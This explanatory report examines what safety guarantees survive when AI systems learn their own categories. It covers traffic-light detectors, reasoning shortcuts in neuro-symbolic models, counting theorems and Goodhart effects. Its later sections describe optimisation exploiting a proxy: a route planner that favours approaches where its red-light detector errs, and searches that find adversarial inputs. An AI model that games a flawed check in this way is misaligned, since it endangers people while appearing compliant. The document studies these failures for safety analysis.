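# Safety guarantees and learned concepts: what is lost when an AI system forms its own categories

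## What a safety guarantee says, and what changes when the category is learned

A safety guarantee is a claim that a machine will avoid a stated harm as long as stated conditions hold. Lifts, railway signals and aircraft controls come with such guarantees, and engineers have mostly built them from written rules that pair a condition with a response. "If red light, stop" is such a rule for a self-driving car.

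The rule contains a category, "red light", and some component has to determine when that category applies as the car drives. An engineer can write that component by hand, but in many modern systems a neural network learns the category from examples. Similarly, when a chatbot is supposed to refuse dangerous requests, training plays a large part in determining which requests count as dangerous. The question is what remains of the guarantee when nobody has written down the category's boundaries.

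### From the street to the brakes

Five links connect a red lamp to a stationary car: the scene on the street, the sensor reading (an array of pixel values from a camera), the category (a true-or-false variable in the software), the rule, and the action. Write Red(x) for "a red light faces the car in scene x", s(x) for the pixel array that the camera produces there, and c for the detector that turns the array into true or false. Programmers can prove the following about the rule:

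whenever c(s(x)) is true, the software commands the brakes.

People at the crossing want something else:

whenever Red(x) is true, the car stops.

The proof about the rule guarantees that the car stops at red lights only if two more statements are true. The first is that the car stops in time whenever the software commands the brakes, which is a matter for brake tests and the physics of tyres. The second is that c(s(x)) is true whenever Red(x) is true, and work on the rule cannot establish this. If the proof is flawless but the detector misses one red light in a thousand, the car will run one red light in a thousand unless something else makes it stop.

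*The meaning of requirements* (Jackson, 1997), a software engineering paper, gives the general form of the chain as E, S ⊢ R. The requirement (R) must follow from known facts about the environment (E) and a specification of the machine (S), without any further knowledge of the world. Jackson's example is a lift. A sensor comes on when the rising car is 8.25 inches below a floor, and the car coasts another 8 inches after the motor cuts out. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on therefore stops the car a quarter of an inch below the floor. The program handles only the symbol "sensor on", but measured facts tie that symbol to the position of a real lift.

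Those ties are never perfect. Jackson observed that people can argue about whether one car hit another, but not about whether someone hit a key on a keyboard, because engineers built the keyboard to remove the doubt. Each basic term in a requirement needs an informal rule for recognising the thing it stands for. Hard cases will always remain, and the claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than those rules. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve, not the valve's position. Jackson counts the mistake among the contributory causes of the accident, which did not involve machine learning.

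### A boundary someone wrote and a boundary no one wrote

Traffic lights suit a hand-written detector better than most things on the road. Fairfield and Urmson (2011), in *Traffic Light Mapping and Detection*, gave the car a map of the lights' positions in three dimensions, so that the software could predict where a light should appear. Their map also recorded what each light controls. Now suppose an engineer adds a colour threshold: inside the box where the map places the signal, count the pixels with a red value above 200 and green and blue values below 80, and report a red light if there are more than fifty. (The numbers are invented.)

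Anyone who reads that definition can list its errors without a road test. A red lorry behind the signal will trigger it. It will miss a lamp that low sun has bleached to pale pink, and it will miss every temporary signal at roadworks because the map has no box for them. The definition is crude, but it gives an answer for every possible pixel array, and a person can work out that answer in advance.

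Developers instead give a network shaped data, meaning examples, labels or rewards that they select and weight so that training produces the behaviour they want. Training produces a learned concept, an internal variable that the system uses as a category, whatever the engineers call it. This concept also has a boundary, since every pixel array falls on one side or the other. But the boundary is implicit in a very large set of numbers, and nobody can tell from reading them whether it matches the concept's intended meaning, the set of real situations to which the engineers want it to apply. Schwalbe (2022), in *Concept Embedding Analysis Based Methods for the Safety Assurance*, described the resulting difficulty for people who have to check such a network. Their requirements use human concepts (her example is that eyes usually belong to an obstacle), but the input images and the values in the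 middle layers are not symbols of anything until someone works out how to link them to such concepts.

*Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) roughly estimates how many of the checking methods in the road-vehicle safety standard ISO 26262 still work when engineers cannot read a component's implementation or lack a specification (a precise statement of the property the component must have). The estimates weight each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. If engineers have a specification but cannot read the implementation, 26 per cent of the verification methods and 97 per cent of the testing methods still work. If they can read the implementation but have no specification, about half of each still work. A network that recognises pedestrians tends to lack both a specification and a readable implementation.

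### What training adjusts

A neural network is a long formula. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. Units feed other units, layer after layer, and the last layer produces a score, say 0.3 for "red light". If a person has labelled the image as red, the score should have been 1. Training measures the error, which on one common measure is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower it, and nudges the weight the helpful way:

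new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w

where L is the error and η a small step size. The procedure, gradient descent, then repeats with more images until the errors are small.

The calculation uses pixel values, weights, the score and the label, but not the lamp itself. Any pattern in the pixels that correlates with the label will reduce the error, whether it comes from the lamp, the brake lights of the cars ahead or the queue of people waiting to cross. If developers label only the final action, stop or go, the labels no longer include even the words "red light", and training can make the variable with that name represent almost any mixture of patterns that helps predict the action. Labels for the concept itself, known as concept supervision, narrow what the variable can represent, but they do so directly only for the images that have them.

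In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) mentions a well-known case in which a network may tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. He also explains why training data do not fully determine what a network learns. Networks often have more weights than there are training examples, so infinitely many settings of the weights fit the examples perfectly and still differ from the best possible predictor. Even the best predictor is defined only for inputs that have some probability of occurring; for other inputs, nothing determines what the network ought to output. The standard theorems of statistical learning theory, which guarantee good performance on new data for limited families of functions, do not apply because networks can express too rich a family of functions.

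Still, Freiesleben concludes from the practical record that networks come close to the best predictor in many settings, and he thinks they probably learn some human concepts along with some non-human ones. So training may well produce a good "red light" variable, but no step in training compares that variable with actual lamps.

### How a learned concept can fail

A system can behave correctly even when one of its learned concepts has the wrong meaning. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) give a driving example in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, where a variable named "red_light" also fires for pedestrians. The car still makes the correct decision because it has to stop for both. They call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that the learned concepts give correct outputs on the training data although at least one of them lacks its intended meaning. A test that checks only whether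 the car stops and goes correctly on similar roads will not reveal the error. It becomes a problem when an engineer assumes from the name that the variable detects only red lights, and then uses it in a new rule or proves a theorem about it.

Distribution shift, a difference between the situations met in use and those in the training data, exposes a different weakness. A concept that worked on everything the developers collected may fail when the car drives somewhere with signals mounted sideways, or when the lens ices over. Salay and Czarnecki point out that conditions in use can drift away from the training set over time, and that even a representative set may hold too few dangerous cases, since these are often rare. Coverage, meaning which combinations of real conditions occur in the data, matters more than the number of images, so another million images of the same junctions in the same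 weather would add little.

Errors too rare to matter in ordinary driving can matter under optimisation pressure, which is the strength with which a search, a training process or an attacker selects for a high score. The detector's output is a proxy, a score that stands in for the thing people care about, and optimising that score tends to lead to cases where it doesn't match the lamp's actual state. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) notes that changes to an input so small that people might not notice them can make a learned classifier give the wrong answer. Such an input would seldom arise by chance, but a search can find it, even when no attacker is involved. Suppose training rewards a route planner for short journeys and penalises it each time the car drives through a light that the detector reports as red. Approaches from which the detector misses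 the red lamp then score well, and training will tend to favour them. The detector's error rate on last year's roads is then a poor guide to its error rate on the roads this planner picks.

### The limits of written rules

Hand-written detectors can be unsafe too. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with a strong tailwind. Engineers had tied the aircraft's "landed" condition to the compression of shock absorbers in the landing gear, and the spoilers and thrust reversers stayed locked until that condition was met. According to the Polish investigators' account in *Extracts from the Warsaw Accident Report*, the right-hand gear touched down 770 metres along the runway and the left-hand gear nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. The spoilers and reversers did not deploy until then. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment, killing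 two people.

The investigators blamed other factors as well as the condition: the crew had come in fast and overlooked a tailwind above the permitted limit, and the tyres were sliding on standing water. Still, the software applied the condition exactly as it was written, and the condition was wrong for this landing. A written condition has the advantage that people can identify it afterwards and work out which other landings it would get wrong.

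Many categories have no written condition to check a system against. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) defines a pedestrian as a person within a road who is neither a vehicle occupant nor a rider. People can apply this definition in most cases, but a camera system would first have to recognise a "person", a "road" and a "rider". Defining the category directly in terms of pixels doesn't work either. *CAMUS* (2019), a proposal for building specifications with the help of simulators, points out that every array of pixel values is technically an image, but few of them make sense, and no one can describe which ones do. Anyone who could identify pedestrians from pixel values without mistakes would already have solved the problem that the specification was meant to check. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls formal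 specification of such perception components "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

That difficulty is why engineers turned to examples. But as Salay and Czarnecki argue, a training set cannot replace a specification, because it is finite and may not be representative, whereas a specification covers a whole class of cases, possibly an infinite one. The choice is therefore between two imperfect guarantees. A written detector has a boundary that people can read but that is wrong in many places, while a learned detector often has a better boundary that people cannot read.

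Seshia and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by specifying the behavior of the whole car and leaving the network unspecified. "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" doesn't mention any learned component, and a tester can check it with a measuring device. This helps a good deal with collisions but less with "do not cross the line while the light is red", because whoever checks that property needs independent knowledge of the light's color. A test track or a simulator can provide it. But a result from a simulator covers lamps and pedestrians as the simulator draws them, which leaves open how well those drawings match the street.

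### Proof, statistical bound and engineering argument

Engineers offer three kinds of guarantee for systems like these. A proof, or formal verification, shows that a model of the system has a specified property in every case that a model of the environment allows. A statistical bound gives an upper limit on the failure rate, at a stated confidence level, for situations drawn from the same distribution as the test sample. An engineering argument, which engineers write up as a safety case, links the hazards to safety requirements and the requirements to test results and other evidence, so that a reviewer can judge whether the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

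A proof that a self-driving car follows its rule for red lights assumes that the car's detector identifies them correctly, whereas a statistical test can measure how often it does. If testers draw 3,000 red lights at random and independently from the car's normal routes, compare the detector's output with the actual lamps and find no misses, they can be 95 per cent confident that the miss rate is below one in a thousand. A detector with that miss rate would pass such a test only about 5 per cent of the time (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The figure applies only to those routes in those conditions, not to another city or to inputs picked out by a search rather than drawn at random. If the testers had recorded only whether the car stopped, a detector that confused lamps with pedestrians could also have passed.

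Proving that a whole vehicle is safe would take too much computation, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), so testers search for failures in simulation. They may look for any failure, look for the most likely failures, or estimate the probability of each. Anthony Corso, who led the survey behind the article, remarked that testers can always find some freak situation in which a car in a city crashes, so designers learn little from the fact that a failure exists. Yet only two of the nine available tools his group reviewed did more than find failures, and only one of those two estimated probabilities.

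A safety case can combine proofs, test statistics and measures such as a fallback for when glare blinds the camera. But its steps are partly written in ordinary language. A reviewer who accepts the single line "The detector recognises red lights" has accepted that the symbol for a red light corresponds to actual red lights in the street.

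## Theory: correct behaviour does not fix what a learned concept means

A car's correct stops are easy to record, but researchers have proved for one class of systems that even many correct stops do not, in general, settle what the car's "red light" variable means. They have also worked out some conditions under which correct stops do settle it.

The systems are neuro-symbolic predictors. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an image into variables with names such as "red light" and "pedestrian", and a fixed, written rule turns those variables into an action. Labelling every concept in every image is expensive, so developers mostly label only the action, and training adjusts the extractor until the rule's output agrees with those labels. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, formally defined the reasoning shortcuts that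 can result and showed how to count them.

### The car and the ambulance

Their example is the car whose "red light" variable is also true for pedestrians. Its rule is "stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian", and its training images are labelled only "stop" or "go". Suppose its "pedestrian" variable is never true, and a manufacturer puts the same extractor into an ambulance, whose rule lets it pass red lights in an emergency if no pedestrian is in the way.

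| On the street | "Red light" | "Pedestrian" | Car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | false | false | goes | goes |
| Red light | true | false | stops | goes |
| Pedestrian | true | false | stops | goes |
| Both | true | false | stops | goes |

The car behaves correctly in all four rows, but the ambulance drives at the pedestrian in the last two. This requires two errors together, because if "red light" also fired for pedestrians but "pedestrian" worked properly, the ambulance would still stop. An engineer could prove that the car stops whenever its "pedestrian" variable is true, because that variable is never true.

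The training images may include every combination of lights and pedestrians, all correctly labelled, and the shortcut will still fit them, because the rule gives the same action for a red light and for a pedestrian. Many of these systems calculate the probability of "stop" by adding up the probabilities of all the concept combinations for which the rule gives "stop". For an image of a pedestrian, the extractor might put 97 per cent on "pedestrian only" or 97 per cent on "red light only". The total for "stop" is the same, so moving probability from one to the other doesn't reduce the training error. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) gives an arithmetic version. If the label on two handwritten digits is their sum, and the sum is 10, nine pairs of digits fit. A network could output 8 and 2 for every such pair without having learned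 to read digits.

Changing the network design does not remove the ambiguity. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that shortcuts can occur whenever the rule allows wrong concepts to produce the correct label, including in systems that soften the rule or use it only as a training penalty.

### Counting the meanings that fit the labels

To count shortcuts, one compares the learned variables with what the scene really contains. Write g for the true contents, so that (1, 0, 1) stands for a green light, no red light and a pedestrian. Write f(x) for the extractor's output on image x, which is a probability for each combination of the learned variables. Then

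α(g) = the average of f(x) over all images x whose true contents are g

is a map from true concepts to learned ones. If every variable has its intended meaning, α(g) = g for every g. In the ambulance example, α sends "pedestrian only" to "red light only".

Let β be the rule, so that β(g) is the correct action for contents g. A map gives perfect labels if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

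The counting theorem covers deterministic maps, which send each g to exactly one combination. The number of deterministic shortcuts equals the number of learnable maps that meet this condition, minus one for the intended map. The theorem assumes that the image determines what the scene contains (no lorry hides the lamp), that the contents determine the correct action, and that training reaches the best possible score on unlimited data.

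Suppose a car uses three yes/no concepts, green light, red light and pedestrian, and should go only when there is a green light and no red light or pedestrian. There are eight combinations, and 8⁸ = 16,777,216 ways to map combinations to combinations. If all eight occur in training, green alone has to map to itself, because no other combination makes the car go. Each of the seven "stop" combinations can map to any of the seven. So 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give perfect labels, and only one of them is intended. (These counts were worked out from the theorem for this report and do not come from the papers.)

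The overview by Marconato and colleagues, revised in August 2026, gives the general pattern. If M combinations lead to the same action, they multiply the count by M to the power M. Extra conditions can greatly reduce the count.

| Condition added to perfect labels | Calculation | Maps left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7⁷ | 823,543 |
| Labels for "pedestrian" | 4⁴ × 3³ | 6,912 |
| Different contents must give different variables | 7! | 5,040 |
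| Labels for "pedestrian" and "red light" | 2⁶ | 64 |
| Each variable depends only on its own true concept | one choice for each variable | 1 |
| As in the row above, but training lacks "green light and pedestrian, no red" | two choices for "pedestrian" | 2 |

Concept supervision for "pedestrian" splits the seven "stop" combinations into four with a pedestrian and three without, and each combination can then map only to one in its own group. Many maps remain, but they all report pedestrians correctly, so the ambulance is safe. Developers could get the same reduction without labelling pedestrians by adding the ambulance's stop and go labels for emergencies, because in an emergency "stop" means that there is a pedestrian. This is a small case of multi-task learning, in which several rules share one set of concepts and each excludes maps that the others allow.

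If developers penalise the network when it cannot redraw the image from its variables, it tends to give different contents different values. That excludes the map in the ambulance example, which merges pedestrians with red lights, but not a map that swaps them, which is just as bad for the ambulance.

A large number of possible maps does not necessarily make the system dangerous, or give the probability that it is. With labels for "pedestrian" and "red light", the 64 remaining maps differ only in whether "green light" comes on in scenes where the car has to stop anyway. Of the original 823,543 maps, 4⁴ × 7³ = 87,808 report a pedestrian whenever there is one, while the other 735,735 would send the ambulance at a pedestrian in at least one combination. Those are 89 per cent of the maps, but training does not draw maps at random, so this is not the probability of getting a dangerous extractor.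 *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2025) relates the expected error to how much the solutions that fit the data disagree with one another, which is closer to what a safety engineer needs.

### One missing combination

If each variable can depend only on its own true concept, correct behaviour leaves only the intended map. The car must go at a green light alone, so "green light" has to be true when the green lamp is lit, "red light" has to be false without a red lamp, and "pedestrian" has to be false without a pedestrian. The car must stop at an unlit signal with no pedestrian, so "green light" has to be false without a green lamp. It must stop when a faulty signal shows green and red together, so "red light" has to be true when the red lamp is lit. It must also stop at a green light when a pedestrian is in the road, so "pedestrian" has to be true when there is a pedestrian.

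Only scenes that combine a green light, a pedestrian and no red light can show whether the "pedestrian" variable is true when a pedestrian is present. In every other scene with a pedestrian, a red light or the lack of a green one already stops the car. If the developers never collected a scene with that combination, two maps fit the data perfectly. One is the intended map, and in the other "pedestrian" is always false. A car with the always-false variable drives on when someone steps out while the light is green. This can happen without any change to the rule or the vehicle, and the car will still get a perfect score on a test set with the same gap.

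The restriction is hard to build. The light detector could receive only the part of the image where a city map places the signal. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) suggest using an object detector to split an image into objects and processing each one separately, which they call extremely helpful against shortcuts. But the object detector is usually a trained network too, and a pedestrian it misses never reaches the "pedestrian" variable. Even after cropping, a red jacket could appear inside the signal's box, and the "red light" variable would again depend on a pedestrian.

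### Perfect labels with unbounded concept error

The number of shortcuts doesn't give the size of the error. Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, compare two quantities:

concept loss = the average of −ln(probability given to the true combination)

label loss = the average of −ln(total probability given to all combinations that fit the label)

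Training reduces the label loss, but an engineer who wants to reuse the concepts needs a low concept loss. Yang and colleagues call the difference between the two losses the shortcut risk.

Whether the difference can grow depends on how many combinations each label rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out seven of the eight combinations and "stop" rules out one. If a share q of the training scenes has the label "go", the average is 7q + (1 − q) = 1 + 6q. Yang and colleagues call this average the complexity of the knowledge. By their theorem, if the average is lower than the number of combinations minus one (here 7) and the network can learn any mapping, then some extractor has a label loss of zero while its concept loss goes to infinity. The average in the example reaches 7 only if q = 1, so the theorem applies as soon as the training data contain scenes where the car has to stop.

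The infinity comes from the logarithm. If the extractor gives the true combination a probability of one in a hundred, that scene adds 4.6 to the sum; at one in a million it adds 13.8, and there is no upper limit as the probability approaches zero. So the theorem is about an extractor that is certain and wrong, and it does not mean that the harm is unlimited or that every reading is wrong. Yang and colleagues describe the concepts as wrong on all samples, but in the driving example the extractor must read the "go" scenes correctly, because only one combination fits "go". Errors on the "stop" scenes are enough to make the average infinite.

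Yang and colleagues also prove upper limits on the shortcut risk for networks that cannot learn every mapping. One limit holds if the extractor is never very confident, meaning that its highest probability for any image is at most η times its lowest. The expected risk is then at most

½ ln(C − D) + ln η + ½ ln C

where C is the number of combinations and D the complexity of the knowledge. With half the driving scenes labelled "go" and η = 10, this comes to about 4.0. An extractor that ignored the image and gave each of the eight combinations the same probability would have a risk of about 1.0, so a limit of 4.0 certifies very little here.

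The other limit assumes that, after pre-training on labelled concepts, the extractor gives no wrong combination a probability above some small ε for any image. If ε is 0.05, the true combination always gets at least 65 per cent, so the assumption already rules out an extractor that is badly wrong. This is a reasonable goal, but the developers would have to use concept labels to show they had met it before they could apply the theorem. Even a few labels can help on simple tasks. Galván-López and colleagues' method, which uses one labelled image for each digit, read 96 per cent of digits correctly on a sums task, against 27 per cent for an earlier method without such images.

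### Conditions under which labels recover the meaning

The counting theorem does not cover extractors that split their probability between meanings. If two deterministic maps fit the labels, infinitely many mixtures of them can, in principle, fit too. Bortolotti and colleagues proved that engineers need not check the mixtures separately, because if there are no deterministic shortcuts, every model with the best possible score on the labels has the intended concepts.

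Besides the assumptions of the counting theorem, this result requires an assumption about the rule, called extremality. When probability is split between two combinations that lead to different labels, the most likely label must get less probability than it would from the better of the two combinations alone. Ordinary probabilistic reasoning has this property. If a system is unsure whether two digits are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2, it has to divide its probability between the sums 1 and 2, which lowers its score. Without extremality, a vague extractor could score as well as a correct one.

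When the count isn't zero, an extractor should at least be uncertain, but many extractors can't represent the uncertainty. Suppose a network outputs a separate probability for each variable and treats the variables as independent. Given an image of a pedestrian at a green light, it would express uncertainty between a red light and a pedestrian by setting both probabilities to 50 per cent. Multiplying them then gives a 25 per cent chance of neither, which means "go", and training penalises that. The network gets a better score by committing to one of the two, even if it is the wrong one.

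Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf (2026), in *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference*, remove the false confidence by averaging the extractor's output over relabellings that leave the action unchanged. If all such relabellings count in the driving example, each of the seven "stop" combinations gets a probability of one seventh, and four of the seven include a pedestrian. The extractor then reports a 57 per cent probability of a pedestrian in every scene where the car has to stop, including those with nobody in the road. This figure reflects the extractor's real uncertainty and gives an engineer reason not to use the extractor in an ambulance, but it doesn't help anyone find a pedestrian.

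The bigger practical difficulty is that the zero-count theorem applies only to extractors that achieve the best possible score. Suppose each variable depends only on its own concept and the training data contain the crucial scene, a pedestrian at a green light, but only once in 20,000 images. The count of shortcuts is zero, so perfect training would recover all three concepts. But an extractor whose "pedestrian" variable is always false gets only 0.005 per cent of the labels wrong. Most developers would be happy with that score, yet the theorem does not apply to this extractor because the score is not exactly optimal.

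### How much a small label error guarantees

Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, proved a bound that allows for small errors and finite data. In their basic setting, each training example consists of M inputs drawn independently from the same distribution. One classifier classifies each input separately, and a known rule combines the results into the label. In the standard example, the inputs are two handwritten digits (M = 2) and the label is their sum.

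The bound requires that the rule give different labels for "all inputs are a" and "all inputs are b" whenever a and b are different classes. Sums meet this condition. For example, two 1s add up to 2 and two 7s to 14. The exclusive-or of two bits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, does not meet it, because two zeros and two ones both give 0. A classifier that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 would still get every label right. Reading each input separately is therefore not enough to guarantee that a classifier identifies the inputs correctly.

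If the condition holds, a short argument leads to the bound. Let p be the share of all inputs that are 1s which the classifier misreads as 7s. In a share pᴹ of the examples this happens to all M inputs at once, and the condition ensures that the label is then wrong. So pᴹ cannot exceed the label error, and p cannot exceed its M-th root. Adding up over all pairs of classes gives

concept error ≤ constant × (label error)^(1/M)

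for small label errors. When M is 2 this is a useful guarantee. It weakens quickly as M grows. Imagine that a car divides each image into twenty patches, that one detector checks every patch for an obstacle, and that the label is "stop" if any patch contains one. This rule meets the condition. But if every patch in the training scenes contains an obstacle and the detector misses half of them at random, all twenty readings fail together in only about one scene in a million (0.5²⁰). Put the same detector on a street with one pedestrian in one patch, and it will miss every second pedestrian.

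Training scenes packed with obstacles are an extreme case, but the bound has to hold for every possible distribution of the data. The amount of data it requires also grows steeply, roughly as c^(2M−2)/εᴹ, where c is the number of classes and ε is the concept error developers will accept. For an error of 1 per cent, ignoring constants and logarithms, this is a million examples for two digits and more than 10⁵¹ for the twenty patches. Wang and colleagues show that if changing one particular reading always changes the label, as it does in a sum, the concept error falls in proportion to the label error and far fewer examples are enough. "Stop if anything is in the way" is not such a rule, because adding a second obstacle does not change the label.

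Wang and colleagues extend the result to several classifiers for different kinds of input, and to unknown rules. The independence assumption still fits street scenes poorly, because patches from one foggy image are all foggy, and people tend to wait at crossings where the lights are red.

### Networks without named concepts

Most large networks, including most language models, have no layer of named variables followed by a written rule, but the negative part of the theory still applies easily to them. The training error depends on a network's outputs, so an internal change that leaves the outputs the same does not affect it. For example, if two units in a layer are swapped along with the weights into and out of them, the network behaves exactly as before, so its behaviour cannot determine that unit 17, say, is the one for red lights.

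Bortolotti and colleagues take a step in this direction with models that learn the rule together with the concepts. The variables then have no names, so one can at best recover them up to their order and up to swaps such as yes for no. In the driving example, with all eight combinations in the data, 40,611,200 pairs of a map and a rule give perfect labels. (This count, too, is calculated here from the theorem, by summing over all 256 possible rules.) Only 48 of them have the intended meaning, one for each combination of the six orders of the variables and the eight ways to swap yes and no. Some of the others reduce the whole scene to a single variable, "reason to stop", and have no separate concept of a pedestrian.

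The positive results are much harder to transfer. They require a list of the true concepts, a finite set of values for each learned variable, and an action that depends on the image only through those variables. In an ordinary network, the action can depend on thousands of continuous quantities at once, and there is no agreed list of concepts to compare them with. Without such a list, "the number of shortcuts is zero" has no clear meaning. Bortolotti and colleagues leave the extension to general neural networks and large language models for future work.

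There is also a fair objection to the negative results, which is that the theorems mostly treat scenes as bare symbols and let the extractor learn any mapping between them. They give the intended map no more weight than one that reports a pedestrian correctly when the light is red, reports a red light instead when the signal is dark, and reports an empty road with an unlit signal when the light is green. Real networks work with pixels, and in pixels a pedestrian looks much more like another pedestrian than like a lamp, so gradient descent may well avoid most of the 823,543 maps. But a network could plausibly learn a single variable for "red light or pedestrian", and the mathematics gives no reason why training should prefer two variables when one is enough. Experiments are needed to show how often trained networks take such shortcuts.

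The same uncertainty applies to a chatbot. If its developers label requests only as "refuse" or "comply", any internal category that agrees with those labels on the training requests will do equally well, whether it tracks danger or merely alarming vocabulary. But a language model has already learned to predict a vast amount of text, much of which depends on the difference between a dangerous request and one that only sounds dangerous. Extra tasks reduce the number of maps in the driving example, so this earlier training probably narrows the range of possible categories too. We can't use the counting theorem to calculate by how much, because nobody has written down the concepts to count.

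## Theory: why optimisation finds the errors in a learned concept

A route planner rewarded for short journeys will tend to favour approaches from which its detector misses the red lamp. More generally, the training labels do not determine where the boundary of a learned concept lies outside the training data. A search for high scores tends to leave that data, or to settle on the few places inside it where the concept is wrong.

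### What the labels leave open

In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines first learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that engineers then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky replied in *Magical Categories* (2008) that a very powerful system of this kind might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Its training photographs would have shown smiles, frowns, cats and cars but no microscopic smiley faces, so a category that includes them would fit the photographs as well as one that excludes them.

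Labelling some pictures does not determine how the rest should be classified. If pictures have four pixels, each black or white, there are 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles. Each label rules out half of the remaining divisions, so ten labels leave 64. Each of the six unlabelled pictures is a smile in 32 of these divisions and a non-smile in the other 32. More labels reduce the number of divisions, but the split on every unlabelled picture stays even. Yudkowsky's example has 256 × 256 pixels and therefore 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures, so almost all of them will always be unlabelled. How a network classifies them depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of a learning procedure to prefer some boundaries to others. The engineers cannot tell from the labels whether this bias will lead the network to classify a new picture as they intended.

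*Reply to AIRisk* (Hibbard, 2006) argues that the smiley-face story contradicts itself because it assumes a machine clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a tiny smiley from a human face. Yudkowsky answered that telling two pictures apart is easy, since their pixels differ, but deciding which of them count as smiles is hard. Someone sorting paintings might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, although she is only paint.

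Later language models have shown that Hibbard was right about recognition. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled that she used to worry about a robot that is told to clean a room and clears away a house of cards because it lacks common sense. She said that Google's Gemini can recognise that somebody probably cares about the house of cards. Dragan, who works on safety at Google DeepMind, now worries that developers have no reliable way to turn this knowledge into the objective the system optimises. Instead, they train the system on a separately learned score. She thinks asking the model directly is promising, but she showed one that answered "no" to a moral question when it had to explain its answer and "yes" when it didn't. Similarly, a self-driving car's language model might be able to identify temporary signals at roadworks, while its planner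 relies on a small detector that was never trained on them.

Stuart Armstrong, formerly of the Future of Humanity Institute, uses "model splintering" for cases where the features used to define a goal stop occurring together, and "concept extrapolation" for extending the old concept to those cases. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he described training photographs in which every smiling person has the word "happy" written on the image and every other person has the word "sad". These photographs give a system no basis for separating the smile from the word. Once it can change the text, it can produce "happy" images of people who aren't smiling. In a driving version, the red lamp is the top one of three in every training image. The car then meets a signal mounted on its side, where the red lamp is no longer at the top.

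Armstrong proposes that the system notice when the features have separated and list the candidate meanings, so that people or further rules can choose between them. Unlabelled images can help it notice. If the training images show either a zero above a zero or a one above a one, hundreds of curves and strokes could serve as the distinguishing feature, but unlabelled images of a zero above a one show that the top and bottom digits can vary separately. He says no theory shows whether extrapolation will succeed, and he expects to learn more from experiments than from proofs.

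Sometimes people have not settled a concept's boundary themselves. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece would not help classify a patient on life support, because the people who would have labelled them never had to consider such a case.

### Ten bad plans in ten thousand

An open boundary does little harm if the system seldom meets the cases beyond it. Suppose a car has 10,000 possible plans for a trip, and its detector has approved all of them as not running a red light, but ten of them do. A planner that picks at random will run a red light on average once in 1,000 trips, the same error rate that a random test of the detector would show.

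Now suppose the planner takes the fastest approved plan. Running a red light avoids the wait, so the ten bad plans may well be the ten fastest. If they are, the planner makes a mistake on every trip, even though the detector is just as accurate as before. If the planner instead takes the fastest of only n plans drawn at random, the chance of a bad choice is about 1 − (1 − n/10,000)¹⁰.

| Plans compared | Chance of choosing a bad plan |
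|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.6% |
| 1,000 | 65% |
| 5,000 | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

These results depend on how the errors are related to speed. If the ten bad plans were scattered at random among the fast and slow ones, every row would read 0.1 per cent, and if they were the ten slowest, a full search would never choose one. There is reason to expect errors to favour fast plans here, because a missed light makes a plan look better than it is and a false alarm makes it look worse, so the search keeps the detector's dangerous errors and discards the harmless ones. The same will often happen with other detectors when following the rule they enforce makes a plan score worse.

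### How a score and a goal come apart

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such collapses, and each could affect a car's planner.

In regressional Goodhart, the score equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high score also selects for noise that raises the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of a coach who picks basketball players by height alone and gets good players, but not quite as good as their height suggests. Similarly, if a system picks the approach to a junction with the clearest "no red light" reading, some of that clarity is probably due to chance. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure.

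Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection leads to a region where the old relationship no longer holds. For example, an instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design limit but read too low above it, so the relationship between reading and damage changes at the speeds that cause the most damage. For the car, this might be an approach at an angle that no vehicle took during data collection.

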